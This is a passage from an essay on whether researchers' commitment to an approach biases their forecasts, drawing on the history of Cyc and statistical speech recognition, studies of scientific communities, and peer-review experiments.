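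The panel shows that insiders could predict trouble, but it is less clear that they could predict it in their own work. Schank belonged to the symbolic camp, but he studied language and memory, and he told the audience that he did not much believe in expert systems. He was forecasting the failure of a competing approach within his own camp. The most reassuring speakers were the man who had built the leading expert system and the man whose agency was paying for such research. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if scientists' stakes influenced their forecasts.

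When a colleague warned Schank that he was promising too much, Schank replied that he could do it all in ten years. Ten years later, he admitted that he hadn't, and that fifty might not be enough. Drew McDermott went further in 1987, when he published a critique of the logic-based program he had helped develop. Commitment evidently did not stop either man from revising a forecast about his own work, although both did so after years of disappointing results.

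### Cyc's estimates and what became of them

Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their subjects because they lacked common sense, and that people would have to type it in. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down in a formal language what everyone knows, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading.

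Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out an unusually specific first plan in *CYC*. They proposed to encode a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, together with the common sense that a reader needs to follow them. They estimated that entering the articles would take about 150 person-years, at a paragraph per person per day. They also listed milestones and what they would do if they missed them. An early milestone was to encode an example of each of about 400 kinds of article. If that was not within reach after a few years, they wrote, it would be time "to rethink the entire project".

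Two years later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) estimated the size of common sense in frames, which are records of single concepts with labeled slots for their properties. Multiplying 30,000 articles by 30 frames each gives 900,000, and Marvin Minsky's guess of four new memories per waking hour from birth to adulthood gives a similar figure. They concluded that fewer than a million frames would be enough to improve performance significantly.

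Cyc had about half a million entries when Lenat (1989) wrote *When Will Machines Learn?* He expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he expected it to become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly by itself. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the title's question was September 1, 1994. By 1989 his estimate of what "everybody knows" was tens of millions of items, and the abstract of a 1990 paper, *Cyc*, put the target at about 100 million axioms.

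| Year | Size of the knowledge base | Labor and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Target: a 30,000-article encyclopedia and the common sense behind it | About 150 person-years to enter the articles, over roughly a decade |
| 1987 | Target: under 1 million frames | About 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade |
| 1989 | About 500,000 entries; 50 million expected by the end of 1994 | Cyc to learn mostly by itself from about then |
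| 1990 | Target: about 100 million axioms | |
| 1995 | About 1 million axioms entered by hand | 100 person-years spent; still "moving toward the transition point" |
| By 2025 | About 30 million assertions | About 2,000 person-years and $200 million spent |

The last row comes from Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which is based on archival research and judges the project a failure. The rows count different things, and Liu reports that a large rewrite around 1990 undid some of the earlier progress, so the sizes don't give an exact forecast error. The prediction that Cyc would start to learn mostly by itself is easier to score. Cyc did not do so in 1994, or in the decade after 1995, when Lenat again had high hopes that it would. Liu says that in 2001 Lenat expected internet volunteers to help Cyc reach 100 million assertions by 2007. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge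 Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for use, 31 years after they started.

By 1995 the project had used 100 person-years, less than either plan allowed for the decade, so the early labor estimates were not the problem. Lenat's mistake was to believe that a knowledge base of roughly the planned size would set off rapid learning. Each time it failed to, he extended the schedule and kept the belief. He did make large changes to other parts of the project. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes how it replaced its original language of frames with a more expressive logic and gave up MYCIN-style certainty numbers, which became unmanageable when dozens of people were inventing them for hundreds of thousands of rules. In Lakatos's terms, the belief about rapid learning belonged to the program's hard core, and Lenat changed only the protective belt around it.

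Lenat is also one of the few people in this history who forecast the prospects of both his own program and its rivals. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum mocked the hope that everything would work if only "our neural net were big enough", and wrote that machine learning would not be an effective way to acquire the initial store of knowledge. In 1995 he wrote that techniques for language understanding and machine learning "would probably never scale up" without something like Cyc. One of his examples was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat argued that statistics could not resolve such cases. Language models, which learn statistical patterns from text without hand-entered facts, now resolve them easily.

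So Lenat overrated his own approach and underrated the alternatives, which distinguishes commitment from general optimism. But his doubts about learning programs came from experience and predated Cyc. In the 1970s and early 1980s he had built two of the most admired ones, AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts in mathematics and other fields. Both ran out of interesting discoveries. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that they had expected computing power to be the limit, but after several thousand hours of computer time, Eurisko was limited by how little knowledge it had to start from. This is a selection effect, in which Lenat's doubts about learning programs led him to Cyc rather than resulting from his commitment to it. Commitment may better explain why he continued to believe in hand-entered knowledge for decades after his predicted dates had passed.

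Lenat's memory of his own confidence also shifted. In 1995 he recalled starting Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success", but in 1989 he had written that he fully expected the project to cause a renaissance in machine learning.

Not everyone accepts that Cyc failed. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, whose group used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus considers Cyc the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can capture significant portions of common sense. That is a reasonable defense of the research, but Lenat had forecast much more.

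### Statistics in speech recognition and translation

While Lenat was hiring people to write rules, a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek was trying to do without them. Jelinek treated speech recognition as a problem of recovering a message from a noisy signal. Given a sound A, the machine looks for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

P(W) × P(A | W)

P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words, which a computer can estimate by counting words and short phrases in a large body of text. P(A | W) is the probability that those words would produce that sound, which the computer estimates from transcribed recordings.

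Translation from French to English has the same form, with an English sentence in place of the words and a French sentence in place of the sound. Two candidate translations of "Il a faim" are "He has hunger" and "He is hungry". Suppose, with made-up figures, that "He has hunger" is ten times as likely as "He is hungry" to be rendered as "Il a faim", because its words match the French one for one, but that English speakers are 1,000 times as likely to say "He is hungry". "He is hungry" then scores 100 times higher, without anyone having to write a rule for the idiom.

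Many linguists thought this was the wrong kind of theory. Noam Chomsky, whose work dominated the field, wrote in 1969 that the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless" notion. He was writing about explaining human language, and a method that is useless for that purpose can still transcribe dictation. The AI researchers in DARPA's speech project of 1971 to 1976 mostly tried instead to combine rules about sounds, grammar and meaning. Harpy, the only system that met DARPA's target, relied mainly on searching a precompiled network of permitted sentences.

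Shared tests settled the dispute, because researchers who disagreed about what language is could still agree on how to count wrong words. From the mid-1980s, DARPA had competing groups transcribe the same recordings and counted their errors. In 1988, Kai-Fu Lee's statistical system Sphinx, at Carnegie Mellon, recognized about 96% of words from speakers who were not in its training data, on a task with a vocabulary of roughly 1,000 words and a restrictive grammar. Within a few years, nearly everyone in the field was using statistical methods.

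Statistical methods took longer to gain acceptance in translation. In 1988 Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and other members of the IBM group submitted a paper on statistical translation to COLING, the main international conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer wrote that the field had recognized the approach as mistaken by 1950 and that "The crude force of computers is not science".

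The review is poor evidence of biased forecasting, though it is now famous as an example of researchers refusing to consider a competing approach. It contains no prediction, and nobody has established who wrote it, so the reviewer's commitments are a guess. The conference also accepted the paper, so other people involved must have been more open-minded. The reviewer was wrong to treat a judgment from 1950 as permanent. Unlike researchers in 1950, IBM had millions of words of Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French, and computers that could process them.

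The early results were mixed enough that a linguist working on rule-based translation could reasonably continue with it. In its first published test, IBM's statistical system produced acceptable translations of 48% of 73 short French sentences. In DARPA's comparisons in 1992 and 1993, judges found its output more fluent than that of Systran, an established rule-based system, but less faithful to the original. In 2005 a statistical system from Google came first in the US government's tests on Arabic and Chinese, and in 2007 Google stopped using Systran for its public translation service. From 2016, neural networks replaced this generation of statistical systems.

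### Did outsiders do better?

Critics with no career in symbolic AI also made forecasts about the field. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people cope with everyday situations through bodily skill and a sense of what matters, which nobody can write out as rules. James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He expected useful work on particular applications and on the brain to continue. But he thought the attempt to connect the two through general-purpose intelligent machines would fade over about the next 25 years, because the number of possibilities a program must search explodes as problems grow.

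John Pierce was only partly an outsider, since he was a senior research manager at Bell Laboratories, which had studied speech for decades. In a 1969 letter, *Whither Speech Recognition?*, he compared people in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He predicted that performance would remain very limited unless machines understood speech roughly as well as native speakers.

| Forecast | About 20 years later | In 2026 |
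|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: handwritten rules will not capture everyday understanding | Right | Still right about rules |
| Lighthill: work on general-purpose machines will fade, while specific applications advance | Mostly right | Wrong about general-purpose systems |
| Pierce: speech recognition will stay very limited without a native speaker's understanding | Right about the limits | Wrong; statistical systems were taking dictation by the late 1990s without such understanding |

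Judged at 20 years, they look much better than the boldest insiders, but it is easy to be more accurate than Simon's 1965 forecast about machines doing all human work. The typical insider was more cautious than the ones people quote. When the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists for an article published in the same year as Lighthill's report, most of them expected human-level machines to be at least 20 years away.

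Pessimists could also forecast well without knowing which projects would succeed. Suppose researchers announce ten ambitious milestones with deadlines and meet one. Someone who gives every milestone a 10% chance has an average Brier score of 0.09, while an enthusiast who gives every milestone a 70% chance scores 0.45 (lower is better).

A better test is whether the critics could tell promising approaches from unpromising ones, and Dreyfus is the only one of the three who left enough evidence to apply it. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote sympathetically about the revival of neural networks and thought that Minsky and Papert's camp had dismissed them too soon. But they suspected that networks, too, might be getting a deserved chance to fail. They argued that a network might require human needs and emotions and a humanlike body to generalize as people do. Language models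 have none of these, yet they generalize well enough to write essays and computer programs. Dreyfus saw the problems with symbolic AI more clearly than its proponents did, but he did not foresee what neural networks would achieve.

Lighthill and Pierce also influenced the results they were predicting. British funders cut AI research after Lighthill's report, and Bell Laboratories did little work on speech recognition until Pierce left in 1971. Slow progress afterward is weaker evidence for their judgment than it would be if their forecasts had not affected the research.

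### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward, drew a general lesson from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. In his account, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied them personally, but progress then leveled off. The breakthroughs eventually came from people who relied on search and learning, which improve as computers get cheaper. The lesson is bitter because the losing researchers had put their own insight into the approach that lost. Sutton comes close to saying that commitment biases forecasts, and he adds that the error always favors built-in human knowledge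 over general methods.

Speech recognition and Cyc fit the rule well. Translation fits with a qualification, because IBM's system needed the parliamentary debates as much as fast computers. XCON fits less well, because Digital got years of value from handwritten rules and could hardly have waited for something better.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that successful neural networks for vision depend on human ingenuity too. Their designers built in the fact that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture, so the network did not have to learn it. On this view, researchers still supplied knowledge, but in a different form. Brooks also objected that the cost of computing would not keep falling as it had.

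Sutton's lesson is also hard to use in judging past forecasters. Eurisko was a general method that used a great deal of computing for its time, and it stopped producing new results. A defender of Sutton can answer that several thousand hours on a computer of the early 1980s was far too little. That may be true, but the same answer could be given for every failure, and it would not have helped a funder in 1982 decide when to stop waiting. The lesson is a good reason to doubt people who say that a method cannot scale, but it is much less help in choosing among the many methods that might.

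Sutton also had his own program to defend, reinforcement learning, which is one of the approaches his rule favors. He has since criticized large language models for depending on human-written text, though the people who built those models often cite his essay in support of them.

### How hindsight picks the cases

If experts gave a rival approach a 10% chance on 100 occasions, and 10 of the rivals succeeded, the experts were perfectly calibrated. A historian who collects famous dismissals would still find 10 embarrassing quotations and probably none of the other 90. The COLING review survived because the statistical approach it dismissed went on to succeed, and Brown and Mercer presented it to language researchers in 2013. Reviewers must have written equally contemptuous things about papers that deserved it.

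Later accounts also simplify the forecasts that do survive. *AI winter* (2021), a copy of a popular encyclopedia article, reports that Schank and Minsky warned the business community at the 1984 meeting that disappointment would "certainly follow". The published transcript of the panel includes Schank's warning but no contribution from Minsky, and three other speakers expected AI to come through reasonably well. A reader of the popular version would think that the field's leaders saw the collapse coming, but the transcript shows that they disagreed.

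Hindsight can also make scientists who backed a successful program look like better forecasters than they were. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in 1983, when most people in AI assumed that someone would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Hinton backed the program that succeeded, but Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, doubts that even Hinton fully saw then that a network could pick up meanings by learning to predict the next word.

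Which forecasters look wrong also depends on when they are judged. A collection of experts' worst mistakes could have featured doubters of expert systems in 1985, with XCON's savings as the proof, and Feigenbaum in 1992. To avoid this, an investigator has to choose the forecasters before checking who was right, and then count all of them. The 1984 transcript allows this on a very small scale, because the magazine printed what every panelist said during the boom.

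## Who changes approach: studies of whole scientific communities

Studies of whole scientific communities do not have to rely on famous forecasts, because they also cover people who changed approach quietly and people nobody quotes. Such studies exist for Victorian naturalists, geologists, biomedical scientists and the machine-learning researchers who lived through the rise of deep learning. They record which ideas scientists adopted but seldom what those scientists expected to happen, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

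### Planck's principle

Planck's principle, named after a remark by Max Planck, holds that a new theory wins because its opponents die and younger scientists who grew up with it take their place, not because the opponents change their minds. If this is right, older scientists should accept a new theory later than younger ones, and a scientific community should change its views about as slowly as it replaces its members.

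Planck's own experience is a poor example. His dispute was about thermodynamics, and by his account physicists accepted his view of heat conduction not much more than ten years after he first sought recognition. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond published a test of Planck's principle, based on how British scientists received Darwin's *Origin of Species*. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when the book appeared, to 1869, and found that age had no influence. This is true of the large majority who had accepted evolution by 1869, whose age in 1859 did not predict how soon they accepted it. But the small minority who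 still held out after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it, so Planck's principle describes the holdouts better than the community as a whole.

The effect of age can also change as a theory gains support. The sociologist H. Gilman McCann studied papers from 1760 to 1795, when chemists moved from phlogiston to Lavoisier's oxygen theory. The earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists converted more quickly than older ones only after 1785, when the theory was already winning.

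In a 1988 study of plate tectonics, Peter Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each accepted that continents move. Most geologists still rejected that view well into the 1960s. The few who had adopted it by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not, and for those who adopted it in 1964 the gap was twenty-three years. Discoveries about the seafloor and earthquakes then persuaded many geologists in 1966 and 1967, and the gap narrowed and eventually reversed.

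Messeri's explanation is that supporting a heretical theory harms a scientist's professional standing, and senior scientists can withstand this better than juniors can. Once the theory is respectable, the risk falls, and younger scientists, who are less committed to the old view, move faster. There were few early adopters, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is the opposite of what Planck's principle predicts. The great majority of earth scientists had also accepted plate tectonics by the early 1970s, far too soon for deaths and retirements to explain the change, as the principle would require.

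Other evidence fits Planck's claim better. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and found that scientists early in their careers were more likely to try out newer ideas, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. But most new terms do not challenge anyone's core assumptions, so the finding concerns willingness to try new ideas more than resistance to a rival program.

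The historical tests cover only theories that turned out to be broadly right. They therefore leave out older scientists who showed good judgment by rejecting new theories that later failed.

### When a leading scientist dies

A popular version of Planck's principle is that science advances one funeral at a time. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by measuring what happened to research topics after a leading scientist died. They suspected that earlier tests had found little support for Planck because true revolutions are rare and hard to ignore, whereas ordinary science leaves established scientists more room to hold off a challenge.

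"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts with a sample of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, selected for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of these "stars" died while still publishing or holding grants, at a median age of 61. Of those deaths, 41% were sudden.

Azoulay and colleagues then drew the boundaries of each star's fields without relying on anyone's opinion. They took every paper on which the star was last author in the five years before death, because the last author in the life sciences is normally the head of the laboratory. For each paper, they used a PubMed algorithm to find the most similar articles based on titles, abstracts and subject keywords, regardless of who cites or works with whom. Each set of similar articles counted as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz,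 a yeast biologist who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in that period and so had 12 subfields. One of them, built around a 1998 article on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total.

A subfield might have changed after a star's death for unrelated reasons, so Azoulay and colleagues compared the dead stars' subfields with those of living stars. For each of the dead stars' papers, they found papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. They kept those with a similar number of authors, similar citations and a star within five years of the dead star's age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten such matches, including one on hepatitis C. The matches' related articles formed 31,142 control subfields, belonging to 5,809 living stars. The estimated effect of a death is the change in the dead star's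 subfields minus the change in the controls over the same years.

| Papers in the subfield, without the star's own | Change after the death, relative to controls |
|---|---|
| All papers | +5.2%, which could be chance |
| Papers with at least one former collaborator of the star | −20.7% |
| Papers with no former collaborator | +8.6% |
| Papers with no former collaborator, most-cited 1% | +38% |
| Papers with no former collaborator, least-cited quarter | −3%, which could be chance |

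The changes in the two groups' output almost cancel out at first because collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the papers. In the raw averages, outsiders' papers declined in both sets of subfields after the death, but more slowly where the star had died. The surge in outsiders' contributions that Azoulay and colleagues describe is relative to the control subfields. If outsiders' output in a control subfield fell from 100 papers to 90, an 8.6% effect would mean a fall from 100 to about 98 in the dead star's subfield.

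The new authors were mostly newcomers to the subfield, not the star's established competitors. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent ideas, cited work from outside it and tended not to build on the star's papers. Their articles did not usually overturn what researchers there believed. They published no more in total than before, so they had shifted effort from other topics.

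In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited journals, so few had these means of keeping rivals out. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations and by about 4% after the death of a less-cited one. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a prominent scientist, even when that scientist did nothing to stop them.

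Some barriers to outsiders remained after a star scientist died. Among the more-cited stars, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 22% in subfields whose articles were loosely related and by 7% in tightly knit ones. It rose by 14% where few of the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels, and did not rise measurably where many did. These comparisons are correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction.

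The results differ from Planck's account on the role of age. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the effect for the oldest was small and uncertain. Eminence seems to have deterred outsiders more than old age did. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the results may not apply to fields that depend on expensive shared equipment. The results may also not apply to industry, where much AI research now takes place.

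### Joining neural networks before they were respectable

An unpopular field needs newcomers to survive, even if eminent people deter them. In February 1990 Michael Rappa and Koenraad Debackere sent a twelve-page questionnaire to more than 2,000 researchers in 35 countries who had recently published on neural networks. They received 720 replies, or 38.4% of the questionnaires that presumably arrived. The timing was good because the field had grown from a few hundred people to several thousand within the decade, and many who had joined when it was unpopular were still in it.

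*The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) classified the quarter of survey respondents who entered the field of neural networks earliest as pioneers. Nearly 70% of the pioneers had started work in the field as students, compared with about 40% of the latecomers. The gap is smaller among the 377 respondents who held university positions, where 54% of latecomers had started as students. Pioneers who entered later in life were about 34 at the time, ten years older than the student pioneers. Some of these older pioneers may have retired before the survey, which would exaggerate the students' share.

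Respondents rated their reasons for entering the field on a scale from 1 to 7. The pioneers gave more weight than the latecomers to the intellectual appeal of neural networks, and less to the opinions of leading researchers, other people's successes, recognition from peers and the availability of funding. Pioneers who had started as students gave much the same reasons as those who had started after graduating, though the students cared slightly less about intellectual appeal and more about the chance to build a company.

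The pioneers were also much more determined to stay. They typically said they would continue for more than ten years if progress went on at its current rate, while latecomers said two to five years.

These answers may be inaccurate because people were recalling decisions they had made years earlier, and because fascination is a more flattering motive than money, especially for someone whose unpopular choice has since succeeded. Rappa and Debackere also surveyed only people who had published on neural networks in 1988 or 1989. This excluded pioneers like Nils Nilsson, who had given up and turned to symbolic methods, so the pioneers in the sample were bound to look persistent.

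Even so, the survey is useful evidence about selection. Most pioneers chose neural networks at about 24, before they had a career to defend, and they say they chose them out of interest. If they were more optimistic about neural networks than the symbolic camp was, at least part of that optimism probably came before they had invested in the field. Their determination is also poor evidence of whether they were right. Lenat stayed with Cyc for decades with the same determination, and a survey of his staff in 1990 might well have produced similar answers.

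### Machine learning before and after AlexNet

Neural networks fell out of favor again in the 1990s. Many machine-learning researchers preferred statistical methods such as the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. A computer can reliably find the best solution for a support vector machine, but backpropagation may not find the best one for a neural network. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, describe neural networks just before 2012 as a marginal topic that researchers often dismissed because the networks needed so much computing and seemed to lack theoretical elegance.

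Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, at the University of Toronto. They trained it on graphics chips, which removed much of the objection about computing. According to Bao and Li, neither mainstream researchers nor AlexNet's creators foresaw what followed. Bao and Li add that many academics did not know who the creators were, but this is very unlikely to have been true of Hinton.

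This description relies on later accounts rather than forecasts from the time, and it overstates how united the field was. Speech researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM had already reported that deep networks outperformed the established method. But the camps were divided enough that in 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others started a separate conference for deep learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

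Bao and Li followed 5,359 researchers who published between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine-learning conferences, and tracked their papers there until 2022. They gave each researcher a yearly persistence score from 0 to 100, based on how closely the text of that year's papers resembled the researcher's earlier ones. They then compared the same person's more and less persistent years, adjusting for collaborators, previous performance and the calendar year. This comparison requires people who published in more than one year, so the main estimate comes from about 2,700 of the 5,359.

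The 2025 version of the study reported that researchers who stayed with old topics suffered a "rigidity penalty" in citations, while those who moved toward deep learning but kept weak links to their earlier expertise did best. It also reported that previously successful researchers were slower to adapt and lost influence as a result.

Bao and Li revised the paper in October 2026 and weakened most of these claims, but they still found a citation penalty. After 2013, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower. The penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Comparing papers only with others on the same topic removes about a fifth of the penalty, so topics going out of fashion don't fully explain it.

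But persistent researchers also published more, by about 0.28 papers a year for the same 10 points. Citation-weighted output, which Bao and Li calculated by multiplying the number of papers by their citation rank, rose with persistence.

The revised version also finds that citation rank steadily falls and output steadily rises as persistence increases, so neither peaks at a moderate level of persistence. About 60% of the yearly records after 2012 have scores between 25 and 50, and this group produces the largest share of the field's work only because it contains the most people.

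Bao and Li now describe associations where they earlier described effects. In one additional test, they matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but different persistence afterward. On average, the more persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year than their counterparts. The more persistent researchers' average citation rank was about one point lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

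The claim about successful researchers holds mainly for those who published a lot. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about 3 points higher. Citations mattered very little. Bao and Li estimate that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile in the previous year's citation rank would add only about 1.2 points. They also acknowledge that the apparent loss of influence among highly cited researchers is probably partly regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good years to be followed by more ordinary ones.

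The persistence score does not measure commitment to the losing side, which is a more basic problem for studying bias. It compares researchers only with their own past work, so Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades and continued to do so, counts as persistent, and so does a specialist in support vector machines who ignored deep learning. Researchers whose earlier work was already close to deep learning published more after 2013 and were, if anything, slightly more persistent than others.

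### Why staying with an approach is not a forecast

Even a perfect record of who stayed with support vector machines would not reveal what those people expected of neural networks. Suppose an established researcher thinks a rival approach has a 70% chance of winning. She can publish four papers a year with her current methods, or two if she has to retrain. Let a paper count for 2 if its approach wins and 1 if it loses. Her expected return each year is

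- if she stays: 4 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 5.2
- if she switches: 2 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) = 3.4

So she stays, although she expects the rival to win. Even if she were certain that it would win, she would gain nothing by switching, because she would expect 4 from either approach. A new student who shares her forecast, and who would publish two papers a year with either approach, expects 2.6 from the old one and 3.4 from the rival, and so joins the rival. Although the two make the same forecast, an observer who inferred their beliefs from their behavior would conclude that the professor was biased and the student open-minded.

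The drawbacks of switching in this example are realistic. Bao and Li mention retraining time, career risk and funders' preference for extending established work, and in the revised version they accept that reluctance to adapt "need not be irrational". Access to resources matters too. A researcher who believed in deep learning in 2015 but had no graphics chips or large datasets might reasonably have continued with methods that ran on an ordinary computer.

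The risks of changing approach can also explain why the effect of age differs between cases. Senior geologists switched first when supporting the idea that continents move could damage a reputation, because they were secure enough to take that risk. Productive machine-learning researchers were slow to switch when doing so mainly meant losing output, because they had the most output to lose. Both patterns could occur without one group judging the evidence better than the other.

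The deaths in Azoulay and colleagues' study are the clearest evidence that scientists can change their behavior without changing their forecasts. A death provides no new evidence about which ideas in a subfield are correct, yet outsiders contributed more afterward, probably because they expected a warmer reception. Some may have believed in their ideas for years. Similarly, switching to a program does not prove that someone has come to believe in it. Many of the latecomers to neural networks in 1990 said that funding and other people's successes had influenced them.

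The researchers who stayed may still have been biased. Someone who had misjudged neural networks in 2012 would also have kept working on support vector machines, and an investigator could not distinguish that person from the professor in the example using publication records. An investigator could learn more by making it easier to switch without changing the evidence, for instance by offering a random half of a field's researchers a year's salary and computing time to retrain. Researchers who then switched had probably been held back by the difficulty of switching. Bias would be a more likely explanation for those who refused, though the investigator would still have to ask them how probable they thought it was that the competing approach would succeed.

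## How scientists judge evidence for and against their own approach

Experimenters can study how scientists weigh evidence, which publication records don't show, by giving readers versions of a study that differ only in their results. If readers then disagree about the quality of the methods, they must be reacting to the results. Psychologists have tried this with journal reviewers, students, and scientists on both sides of a dispute, and readers have usually rated a study more highly when it agreed with them. It is harder to show that they were wrong to do so, since a surprising result is a fair reason to suspect a mistake.

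### Mahoney's reviewers

In the 1970s, behaviorist psychologists recommended rewarding children for good classroom work. Critics replied that a reward can make a child less interested in the task once the rewards stop. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) invented an experiment on this question and sent it to 75 people who had reviewed for a leading behaviorist journal. In the made-up study, one group of preschool children won toy prizes for solving puzzles, a second group had the puzzles without prizes, and a third had neither. Weeks after the prizes stopped, the experimenters measured how much each group played with the puzzles.

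Mahoney gave every reviewer the same introduction and methods, but randomly assigned each reviewer one of five versions of the rest. In one version, the rewarded children ended up the most interested. In another, he swapped the labels and data, so the rewarded children ended up the least interested. A third version had no results. The last two had ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted in favor of the behaviorists in one version and against them in the other. He received 67 reviews and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant rejection and 6 meant acceptance without changes.

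| Version | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favor behaviorists | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Results contradict behaviorists | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous results, favorable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous results, unfavorable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Mahoney's manuscript also contained an unintended mistake. The methods section described eight children, which did not fit the way he had supposedly divided them, while the results covered 12. Three of the 12 reviewers who read the favorable results noticed the mistake, compared with ten of the 14 who read the unfavorable ones. These groups are small, and the difference barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

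The reviewers disagreed with one another far more than they expected. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), they predicted agreement of 0.69 in their ratings of the methods, but the actual figure was 0.03.

Mahoney recruited no critics of behaviorism, so he could not show that they would have preferred the opposite results. Reviewers may also favor some findings for reasons unrelated to their own research program. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals each read one of two versions of a clinical trial. Those who read that the treatment made no difference found more errors, gave the methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend publication than those who read that it worked. This looks much like Mahoney's result, although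 nothing suggests that the orthopedic reviewers had a program to defend. A preference for positive findings explains Mahoney's result less well, because his unfavorable version reported an effect just as clear as the favorable one. But his reviewers were hardest on ambiguous results, even when the discussion section supported their view, so loyalty to behaviorism was not the only influence on their judgments.

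### Parapsychologists and skeptics

In a 1993 experiment, Jonathan Koehler avoided a one-sided sample by recruiting both sides of the dispute over telepathy. He contacted 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics through their organizations and asked them to rate a report of a "ganzfeld" experiment. In these experiments, a "receiver" in mild sensory deprivation tries to identify a picture that a "sender" is looking at elsewhere. Koehler varied the reported result and the quality of the procedure, including how well the experimenters separated the sender from the receiver.

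Parapsychologists and skeptics both gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with them, according to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). A general preference for positive results cannot explain this, because the skeptics preferred reports that found no telepathy. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) calls it intriguing that the effect was stronger among the skeptics, but the difference was only marginally significant, and only about 74 parapsychologists and 39 skeptics replied. In their written comments, the skeptics criticized the well-designed experiment less than the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticized both equally. The skeptics may therefore have reacted more to the result, but they also seem to have paid more attention to the quality of the work.

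In another experiment, Koehler led 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences to hold weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then had them rate studies that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. They too favored the studies that agreed, especially if he had given them a strong belief. Because the students had not chosen their beliefs, a selection effect can't explain the result. They also had no career invested in those beliefs, so the experiment shows that belief alone can change how people rate evidence, but not whether years of investment make this bias worse.

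Later experiments found similar effects. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to state a belief about a study's outcome before reading it. Those whose beliefs the study confirmed rated its methods more highly. In *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (2023) showed 623 biology researchers ambiguous graphs and changed only the labels. The researchers tended to see a stronger relationship when the labels led them to expect one, but this effect was weaker among the most experienced biologists. This is a reason to doubt that senior scientists are always the most biased, although experience is not the same as commitment to a disputed program.

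### When suspicion is reasonable

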